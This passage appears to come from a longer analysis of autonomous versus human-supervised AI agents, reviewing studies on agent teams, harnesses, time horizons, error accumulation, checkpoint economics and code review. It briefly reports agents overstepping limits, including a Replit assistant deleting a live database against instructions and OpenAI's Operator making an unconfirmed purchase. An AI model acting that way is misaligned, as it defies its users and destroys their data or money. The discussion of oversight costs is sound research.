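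The claims result is awkward for a company that wants human approval at fixed points. A reviewer would have to catch about 71% of the workflow's failures just to match the 5% failure rate that the other design achieved without review.

Written procedures can still help, and the self-managing model had one too. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested an agent on the same 12 tasks with vague and with precise instructions. The agent passed more checkpoints with the precise ones, at a similar cost. The gains can be much larger where a workflow contains expert knowledge. *StructureClaw* (2026) compared a structural engineering workflow with generic use of the same nine models, and complete success rose from 22.0% with generic use to 82.9% with the workflow. Generic use produced a structural model in 87.0% of runs but met the strict accuracy standard in only 25.0%.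 The workflow combined guidance, checks and a choice of route through the work, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A fixed workflow can also begin as an agent's solution to a new problem. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a system in which software extracts the steps from the record of an agent's work and turns them into ordinary code, which is close to Drexler's idea of a service that builds services. An agent uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens on a task, a mostly fixed workflow with a few calls to a model uses 1,000 to 5,000, and the finished code uses none. This gives specialised software a price advantage on repetitive work that cheaper models can't remove, though a company still needs the agent for anything new.

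### Teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled test of teams. They compared a single agent with four structures:

- An *independent* team works separately, and software joins the answers together.
- A *centralised* team has a manager that assigns the work and checks it.
- A *decentralised* team debates until it reaches agreement.
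- A *hybrid* team has a manager but also lets the workers talk to each other.

The test covered 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark, with the same tools and prompts and a matched budget for reasoning. The results depended heavily on the type of work:

| Work | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | −11% to +6% |
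| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. The financial work suited teams because it splits into parts that agents can do separately. One agent can read the news about a merger, another the company's filings, and a third can study its operations, while a manager combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used its budget on messages.

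Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it does better. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 further comparisons. But a low single-agent success rate does not seem to be enough for a team to help much. In the table, single agents scored well below 45% on both web research and command-line work, and teams improved little on either.

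*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the team, a manager talked to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. With no spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The main reason for using a team was to reduce wrongful changes to customer records, but it did not measurably reduce them.

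Part of the loss may come from how Yang and Shi built their team. The manager planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of the instructions it received to change a record. A better-designed team might have lost by less. Still, garbled instructions are a typical problem when work is divided between a planner and a worker.

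Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason for such losses. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that one member of a team writes for another on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the file it summarises. This is a formal version of Ngo's objection to dividing broad tasks.

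The proof assumes, though, that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered files, so a team that filters the material might do better in those cases. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require several linked facts, giving both the same number of tokens to think with. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

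Teams of agents do have an advantage over single agents on some tasks. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) tested how well models turn factory scheduling problems into working code. A direct request to the model succeeded 14.8% of the time, a single agent 33.3% and a workflow with several agents 59.3%. Most of the team's advantage over the single agent came from fewer coding errors in scheduling models that were otherwise correct. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025), a team's predictions were about as accurate as a single agent's and used 68% fewer tokens, although ten trials of each are too few for a firm conclusion. Both tasks have distinct stages, and running the code quickly shows whether the programming stage has worked.

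### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures create, as estimated from token records. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The ranking is still informative because, of the two, only the centralised team has a manager who sees each result before it goes into the final answer and can reject a bad one.

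Checks by other agents are less dependable. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed attempts by teams of agents that worked in several rounds. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Sometimes an agent with the right answer gave way to a wrong majority. A majority is weak evidence if its members are all copies of one model.

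Other failures begin before any agent starts work. Cemri and colleagues tested seven popular systems for building teams of agents on more than 200 tasks, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises their results. About 42% of failures came from faults in the specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from agents that withheld information or worked on conflicting assumptions, and the rest from poor checking or stopping too early. Better prompts did not fix these problems. We would expect this from Hanson's comparison with firms, because companies also struggle to contract out work they can't specify.

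Cost also limits the size of agent teams. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent achieved about three times as much success per token as a centralised team and five times as much as a hybrid one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that in web development, token use per agent is lowest with about eight agents, but the total cost keeps rising as the team grows.

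In tests by Kim and colleagues on web research, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model. Strong workers under a weak manager also did better than weak workers under a strong one. Having one strong model direct several cheap ones is an obvious way to save money, but these results suggest that a capable coordinator can't make up for narrow services, at least where the services have to do the difficult part.

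### The same model in different software

Structure can greatly affect a model's results even when it assigns no roles and fixes no steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the Standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. With another harness, the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9% and cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

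The difference lies in how much of its earlier work the model can access. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains this using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Each turn, the model had to work out the game again from its remaining past moves and some short notes. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used *compaction*, which summarises a long record. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens.

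Memory raised Astra's score more than additional thinking did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that Sol scored in the Standard harness come from different tests, so the article also warns against comparing them, a mistake TNW itself had made.

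But both of Astra's results came from the same general model, and neither harness included a system specialised for the games. The experiment therefore shows the value of good software around a model, not that specialised models outperform general ones. It doesn't support human supervision either, since the better harness made the model more effective at playing alone. Adding components around a model doesn't always help. One of the leading entries in ARC Prize's 2026 contest got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

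### One general model, many products

Drexler accepted in 2023 that one general model can now power many separate products, a fact that both he and his critics can cite. The engineering and scheduling results support his view that some work divides well, but performance fell when customer conversations and sequential plans were divided, which fits Ngo's objection better.

The measurements give some support to Shah's prediction that unified systems will take over tasks from structured ones as models improve. Dennis and colleagues think earlier models may have needed the external control that now makes their claims system worse, and the 45% rule implies the same trend for teams. But Yang and Shi could not establish whether stronger models gained less from a team than weaker ones, so the trend is far from certain.

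The computer scientist Boaz Barak sees tools and agents more as specialisations than as competitors. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict fixed data, because a developer can't make trillions of small adjustments to a model if each has to wait for an action and a reward. He calls the resulting model an "intelligence forklift", which a small amount of further training and instructions turns into a chatbot or a trading agent. He puts the forklift's share of the computation at 99.9%, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation models as examples. Later models such as o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, may fit this description less well.

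Barak does not claim that people must always stay in the loop, or that a company could get the same economic benefits from tools alone. One critic replied that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition pushes developers to do it. Barak could accept this, since his claim is about where the intelligence comes from. But his argument then gives a company that sells only tools little reason to expect to stay competitive, because a rival can cheaply add the thin layer that turns a predictor into an agent.

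A single system can also combine specialisation and agency. Astra built different tools for each game when ARC Prize let it write and run its own code. For one maze, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the movements of guards. An insurer's agent might do the same with a new type of claim, writing a program that could process the next thousand cheaply. The agent would then spend its time on claims that no existing program could handle. Because it is also most likely to be wrong about those claims, a human handler has the best chance of being worth the cost there.

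## Errors that accumulate over long tasks

A complicated insurance claim can involve dozens of small decisions, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the settlement. Supporters of supervised AI often argue that even an agent that rarely fails at a single step will fail at many long jobs, so a person should check its work along the way. The reasoning is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on when agents fail during a task and how quickly they are improving.

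### From single steps to a half-life

Suppose a job has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *q*, failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the job. The agent then completes the job with probability

*qⁿ*.

A claims agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 20-step claim 82% of the time, but a 100-step claim only 37% of the time. To complete 99% of its 100-step claims, it could make only about one error in every 10,000 steps.

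In practice, many slips are not fatal. An agent that misreads a policy number may notice when its search finds no such policy. If it catches four in five of its slips in time, its rate of fatal errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and it completes 82% of the 100-step claims. The error rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of success on long jobs unless we also know how well the agent recovers, so measuring success on whole jobs is safer.

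METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, has done this mostly for software work. Its staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to AI agents, and estimate each agent's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple formula for these results. If *T* is an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

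*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

This formula assumes a constant *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next short stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so *T* is the agent's half-life. Only the task's total length enters the formula, so an hour's work can be treated as six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps with the same result.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour day's work, but only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. High reliability requires much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The best agent in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR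 estimated 15 minutes, and Ord attributed the small difference to noise.

People fit the formula less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes.

### A hazard that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the hazard change during a task:

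*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's formula. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task proceeds, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in February, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he takes 0.6 as typical of AI agents.

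The two formulas agree at *T* by construction, but differ on either side of it:

| | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at *T*/8 | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Success at *T* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 2*T* | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at 8*T* | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 99% horizon | *T*/70 | *T*/1,160 | *T*/93,000 |

The correction raises agents' predicted reliability on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 14 minutes under a constant hazard, but only on tasks of up to 50 seconds with *k* at 0.6.

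Both figures are quite uncertain. Hamilton's formula does well on long human tasks, giving people a 22% chance of success at 12 hours, but it also implies that someone with a 90-minute horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than 0.06 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better overall, and its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's formula because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's test suite has a few hundred at most.

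It is also unclear why the hazard falls. Agents may settle into a task, as people do, or the data may combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of two kinds of long claim, and its agent's hazard is constant on each kind, with a half-life of eight hours on straightforward claims and one hour on tangled ones. In the first hour, 29% of all attempts fail. In the fifth hour, only 12% of the remaining attempts fail, because most attempts on tangled claims have already failed and nearly all those left are on straightforward ones.

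METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers some evidence for this second explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An insurer using such an agent would gain more from learning to recognise the claims the agent can't handle than from inspecting every claim halfway through.

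### METR's measurements

In 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are nearer four months. METR estimated a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, though METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

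The trend in time horizons is more dependable than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

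Using human time to measure difficulty has another problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This doesn't fit Ord's or Hamilton's formula, because both imply that success falls steadily as tasks lengthen.

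METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained and software can score the results. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or contractor could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need far less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

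*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the rapid growth continued for some abilities, but the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

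METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a mistake in one does not affect the others. Most of an insurer's workload consists of short, separate claims, such as those for dented doors. The argument from accumulated errors does not apply to three days of these claims, but it does apply to a single claim that takes a handler three days.

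### Success on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete tasks given to them by its own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These figures allow a rough test of the two formulas, since the longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones. A constant hazard predicts 21% on the longer tasks from October's 46% on the shorter ones, and Hamilton's formula with *k* at 0.6 predicts 31%. For March the predictions are 5% and 11%. Hamilton's formula, in which the hazard falls over time, comes closer to the results both times, though its predictions are slightly low. But researchers may give agents different kinds of work when a task is long, so this comparison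 can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

An agent's success depends on the kind of work at least as much as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Work that looks finished may still need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

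All these results are well below what METR's horizons might lead a company to expect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that agents are 80% reliable on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was about four hours. Naam thinks the gap is widening and that forecasters should stop using benchmark horizons as a guide to real work.

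Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. Naam mentions estimates that an expert could be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. That alone could turn a four-hour task into a 24-minute one, though OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than the model METR tested in the spring. The low figures therefore don't contradict METR's measurements, but a company that wants to know how long its agent can work unsupervised would do better to test it on the company's own files.

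### A longer horizon and a dependable agent

Suppose an insurer's agent does have a 16-hour horizon on claims and is given one that would take a handler an hour. Under a constant hazard, the agent fails 4% of the time. With *k* at 0.6, it fails 12% of the time. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and each catch saves $950, as in the earlier example, a check is worth up to $32 in the first case and $94 in the second. A reviewer who costs $60 is therefore worth paying for only in the second case, and the insurer can't distinguish the two cases by the 50% horizon, which is 16 hours in both.

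Reliability on short tasks also may not improve as fast as the horizon. If the horizon doubles to 32 hours, the failure rate on the one-hour claim halves under a constant hazard, but falls by only about a third if *k* is 0.6. Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and its *k*. Larger models fail less often overall, but their failures don't seem to be distributed over a task any more like people's. He warns against relying too heavily on this result because the estimates for individual models are noisy.

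Agents with the same success rate can also differ in ways that matter to a company. An insurer might have one agent that always settles nine of ten equally common kinds of claim and always fails at the tenth, and another that fails at random on a tenth of claims of every kind. Both succeed 90% of the time, but the insurer can send the kind the first agent fails at to a person, while any claim given to the second might fail.

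In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed measures to distinguish such agents. To measure consistency, they ran each task five times, calculated its success rate *p*, and averaged (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The agent with predictable failures would score 1 and the one with random failures 0.64. The researchers also measured how well agents coped with reworded instructions and faulty tools, how well they predicted their own mistakes, and how much harm those mistakes did.

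The study applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on simulated customer service and almost none on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Many agents handled a broken tool well but did poorly when someone rephrased the request.

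Some results were more encouraging for autonomy. Newer models broke the rules of the customer-service tests much less often, and their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. But on the assistant tasks, they had not improved at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some recent models were worse at it. An insurer's agent would need this ability to call a handler only when necessary.

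The study covers only two benchmarks, and it ran the models in a single software setup on each. One benchmark was cut to 26 customer-service tasks after other researchers found errors in the rest. The study is still good evidence that an agent can have a high average success rate without being dependable. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. They think this helps explain why coding assistants spread so widely while they were still unreliable, since programmers checked the output before using it.

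### When checkpoints pay

If errors accumulate, one remedy is to check the work at intervals and redo only the part that went wrong. Suppose a job has eight equal stages and the agent completes each correctly 91.7% of the time. It then completes the whole job half the time, since 0.917⁸ is 0.5. The company could choose between two procedures:

- *Check at the end.* The agent does all eight stages, someone checks the result, and the agent starts again if it is wrong. This takes two attempts on average, or 16 stage-runs and 2 checks.
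- *Check every stage.* The agent repeats each stage until it passes. This takes 8/0.917 runs on average, or about 8.7 stage-runs and 8.7 checks.

If a check costs *c* times as much as running one stage, checking every stage is cheaper when

8.7 + 8.7*c* < 16 + 2*c*,

which means that *c* must be below about 1.1. A stage might cost $1 in computing, while six minutes of a handler's time costs $6. At those prices the company should let the agent run to the end and throw away half of its attempts. Human checks pay at every stage only if the stages are expensive to run or very quick to check.

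The result changes dramatically with the agent's success rate:

| Chance of completing all eight stages | Stage-runs and checks, checking at the end | Stage-runs and checks, checking every stage | Highest price at which stage checks pay, in stage-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 and 10 | 10.7 and 10.7 | 104 |
| 25% | 32 and 4 | 9.5 and 9.5 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 16 and 2 | 8.7 and 8.7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 8.9 and 1.1 | 8.1 and 8.1 | 0.11 |

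When a job is much longer than an agent can reliably complete, almost any reasonable checkpoint saves more than it costs. Once the agent completes the same job nine times in ten, a check after each stage must cost less than about a ninth as much as running the stage to be worthwhile, which will usually rule out having a person do it.

This calculation assumes that the final check costs no more than a stage check. That is often true of software, where a computer can run one set of tests at the end, but less true of a long report that someone has to read in full. If the final check costs eight times as much as a stage check, checking every stage is cheaper whatever a stage check costs, because it needs fewer stage-runs and less reading.

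It also assumes that failures are independent, so that every attempt has the same chance of success. GPT-5's record suggests otherwise. On a task that an agent always fails, starting again only wastes money, while a checkpoint at least shows the company where the agent is stuck. But if the hazard does fall as a run goes on, giving each stage to a fresh agent loses that benefit. With *k* at 0.6, a fresh agent would complete each stage only 82% of the time. Checking every stage would then take 9.8 stage-runs and 9.8 checks, and a check would have to cost less than 0.8 of a stage-run.

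Finally, the example assumes perfect checks, but human reviewers miss some errors. The checker also doesn't have to be human. If a test suite can show whether a stage has worked, checkpoints make the agent more competitive without human supervision. Accumulated errors are therefore a stronger argument for modular work with frequent tests than for human supervision. People are still needed to check results that no program can assess, which includes much of the work that calls for judgement.

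### How long the advantage lasts

For any particular task, this advantage of supervised AI shrinks as horizons grow. In the version of his essay on Forethought's website, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord adds that if better models reduce the hazard by the same factor throughout a task, the horizons at every success rate grow by that factor. METR's early data fit this: horizons doubled every 212 days at 50% success and every 213 days at 80%.

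If the pattern also holds at 99%, we can estimate how long agents will take to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time. Under a constant hazard, the horizon has to grow about seventyfold, or just over six doublings. That takes about three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, and two years if they double every four. With *k* at 0.6, it takes about ten doublings, which is six years at the slower pace and nearly three and a half at the faster one. These estimates are extrapolated from software tasks, and agents may well improve more slowly at real work, but they imply a delay rather than a permanent barrier. Meanwhile, companies will give agents longer jobs, which will also need checkpoints.

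The case for a human check is stronger when a mistake can't be undone. An agent that succeeds half the time fails, on average, once for every job it completes. If the company can discard the failed attempt, it loses only the computing cost. But the agent may have sent a payment or deleted a file before anyone looked at the result. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

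Suppose again that a stage costs $1 to run and a human check costs $6. Checking every stage before the agent acts is cheaper than letting it run to the end if the average failed attempt does more than about $33 of permanent damage. If the damage averages $1,000, checking is worthwhile at up to about $150 per check. When failures could do very severe damage, the agent needs reliability far beyond 99%. The US aviation regulator's target, for example, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under a constant hazard, each further "nine", such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, requires the agent's horizon to grow tenfold.

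Companies can make some mistakes reversible, which weakens the case for human supervision. An insurer can keep copies of its files and hold every payment overnight, so that it can redo a stage if the agent makes a bad decision. But it can't recall a letter that has told one customer about another's illness. For irreversible actions like this, having a person check before the agent acts will remain worth paying for long after the agent can settle claims for dented car doors on its own.

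## What human checks cost and what they catch

In the calculations so far, the insurer's reviewer costs $6 a claim and catches 80% of the errors. Both figures are only illustrative, and the argument that human checks are cheap for what they save depends on how close real reviewers come to them. It has three premises:

1. Judging a result costs much less than producing it.
2. People catch a large share of the errors and rarely spoil a result that was right.
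3. Both of these stay true as AI improves.

### Pictures and proofs

The first premise is easiest to accept for pictures. If the insurer wants a drawing of a dented car for a leaflet, an employee can see in seconds whether the AI has drawn the car with five wheels. She doesn't need to be able to draw, and the check gets no harder as the AI gets better. Finding out whether the drawing copies somebody else's work would take her much longer, because she can't tell that from the picture alone.

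A formal proof is a mathematical argument written out so fully that a program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. Finding one may take years, but checking it is usually quick. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* allows for cases like this, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that some answers are easy to check. A mathematician still has to make sure the program has checked the theorem she meant, so she reads the statement and the definitions but can skip the proof. Because software does nearly all the checking, formal proofs support the case for automatic checks more than for human ones.

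### Large code changes

Many software companies required human checks long before AI could write much code. A developer submits proposed changes to a program as a *pull request*, and a colleague inspects them before anyone merges them into the product. Software is therefore a good field for studying how checking changes when production suddenly takes much less effort.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit how much its developers could use AI tools.

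| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, partly because of changes that affected the whole company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for such changes, and their main estimate was a rise to 1.46 times the earlier level.

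The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The shares in the table imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two thirds, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reverted (undid) about the same share of changes as before. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught as much as people had, or perhaps people had never caught many of the errors that lead to a revert. Either explanation would weaken the case for human review. But quality may instead have suffered through defects and hard-to-maintain code that reverts don't measure.

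The study doesn't distinguish between these. It compares developers who started using AI with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months, which gives good evidence about output. But review changed across the whole company at once, and nobody randomly assigned pull requests to human or AI reviewers. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may see smaller gains.

It is also unclear whether AI-written code takes longer to review. He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because they covered narrower tasks. Fast merging may also mean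 little scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it examined, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

Human reviewers seem to be checking code less closely more widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that reviewers across 224 organisations now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The decline affected human-written code too, so AI authorship alone can't explain it. Comments are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say.

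How much human review hurts a company's competitiveness depends on its rivals. Suppose a change takes a developer four hours to write and a colleague half an hour to review. If AI cuts the writing to ten minutes, the total falls from four and a half hours to 40 minutes, and review takes up three quarters of that time. A company that uses AI and reviews every change will easily outcompete one that writes code by hand, but it will have more trouble competing with one that uses the same AI and skips the review.

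### Is review the bottleneck?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the effect of such delays on finished software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and measured what changed after developers adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, *commits* (the small saved changes that make up a project) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

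Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, multiplying the code by *x* while human effort stays the same multiplies output by

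(½·*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

If *x* is 2.8, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

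The bigger difficulty is that review is only one of several human stages. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, but commits rose to only 2.8 times and pull requests to 2.5 times, so most of the gain was lost before a colleague would normally review anything. After review, developers still have to test the product and decide when to publish it, and one release can contain any number of changes. The study is good evidence that writing code faster doesn't produce finished software at the same rate, but it can't show how much of the shortfall would disappear if companies stopped reviewing code. Total use of new apps didn't rise either, which suggests that customers' attention is also scarce.

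### Research and business strategy

A company can at least run code to see whether it works. Research and business strategies often have no such test, so experts have to judge the value of the result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and did essentially all the engineering. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as if for the conference, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

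The agents' main failing was poor judgement. One agent tested a few signals that might show when a model's data had changed, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed. When their ideas failed, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of looking for a better approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems. Expert review caught these faults, which a test of the code alone would have missed.

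But the expert reviewers took days to grade each paper in depth, and they had already spent months on the same question. Each agent used less than half of its $3,000 budget, so a few days of a specialist's time could easily cost more than the model. The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

These papers were also bad enough to be relatively easy to judge. A reviewer can reject a paper after finding one fatal flaw, but to approve it with confidence she has to rule out every flaw she can think of. As AI improves, reviewers may therefore spend longer on each check and have fewer errors to find.

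Ordinary expert review is also less reliable than one might hope. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second round of judging would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

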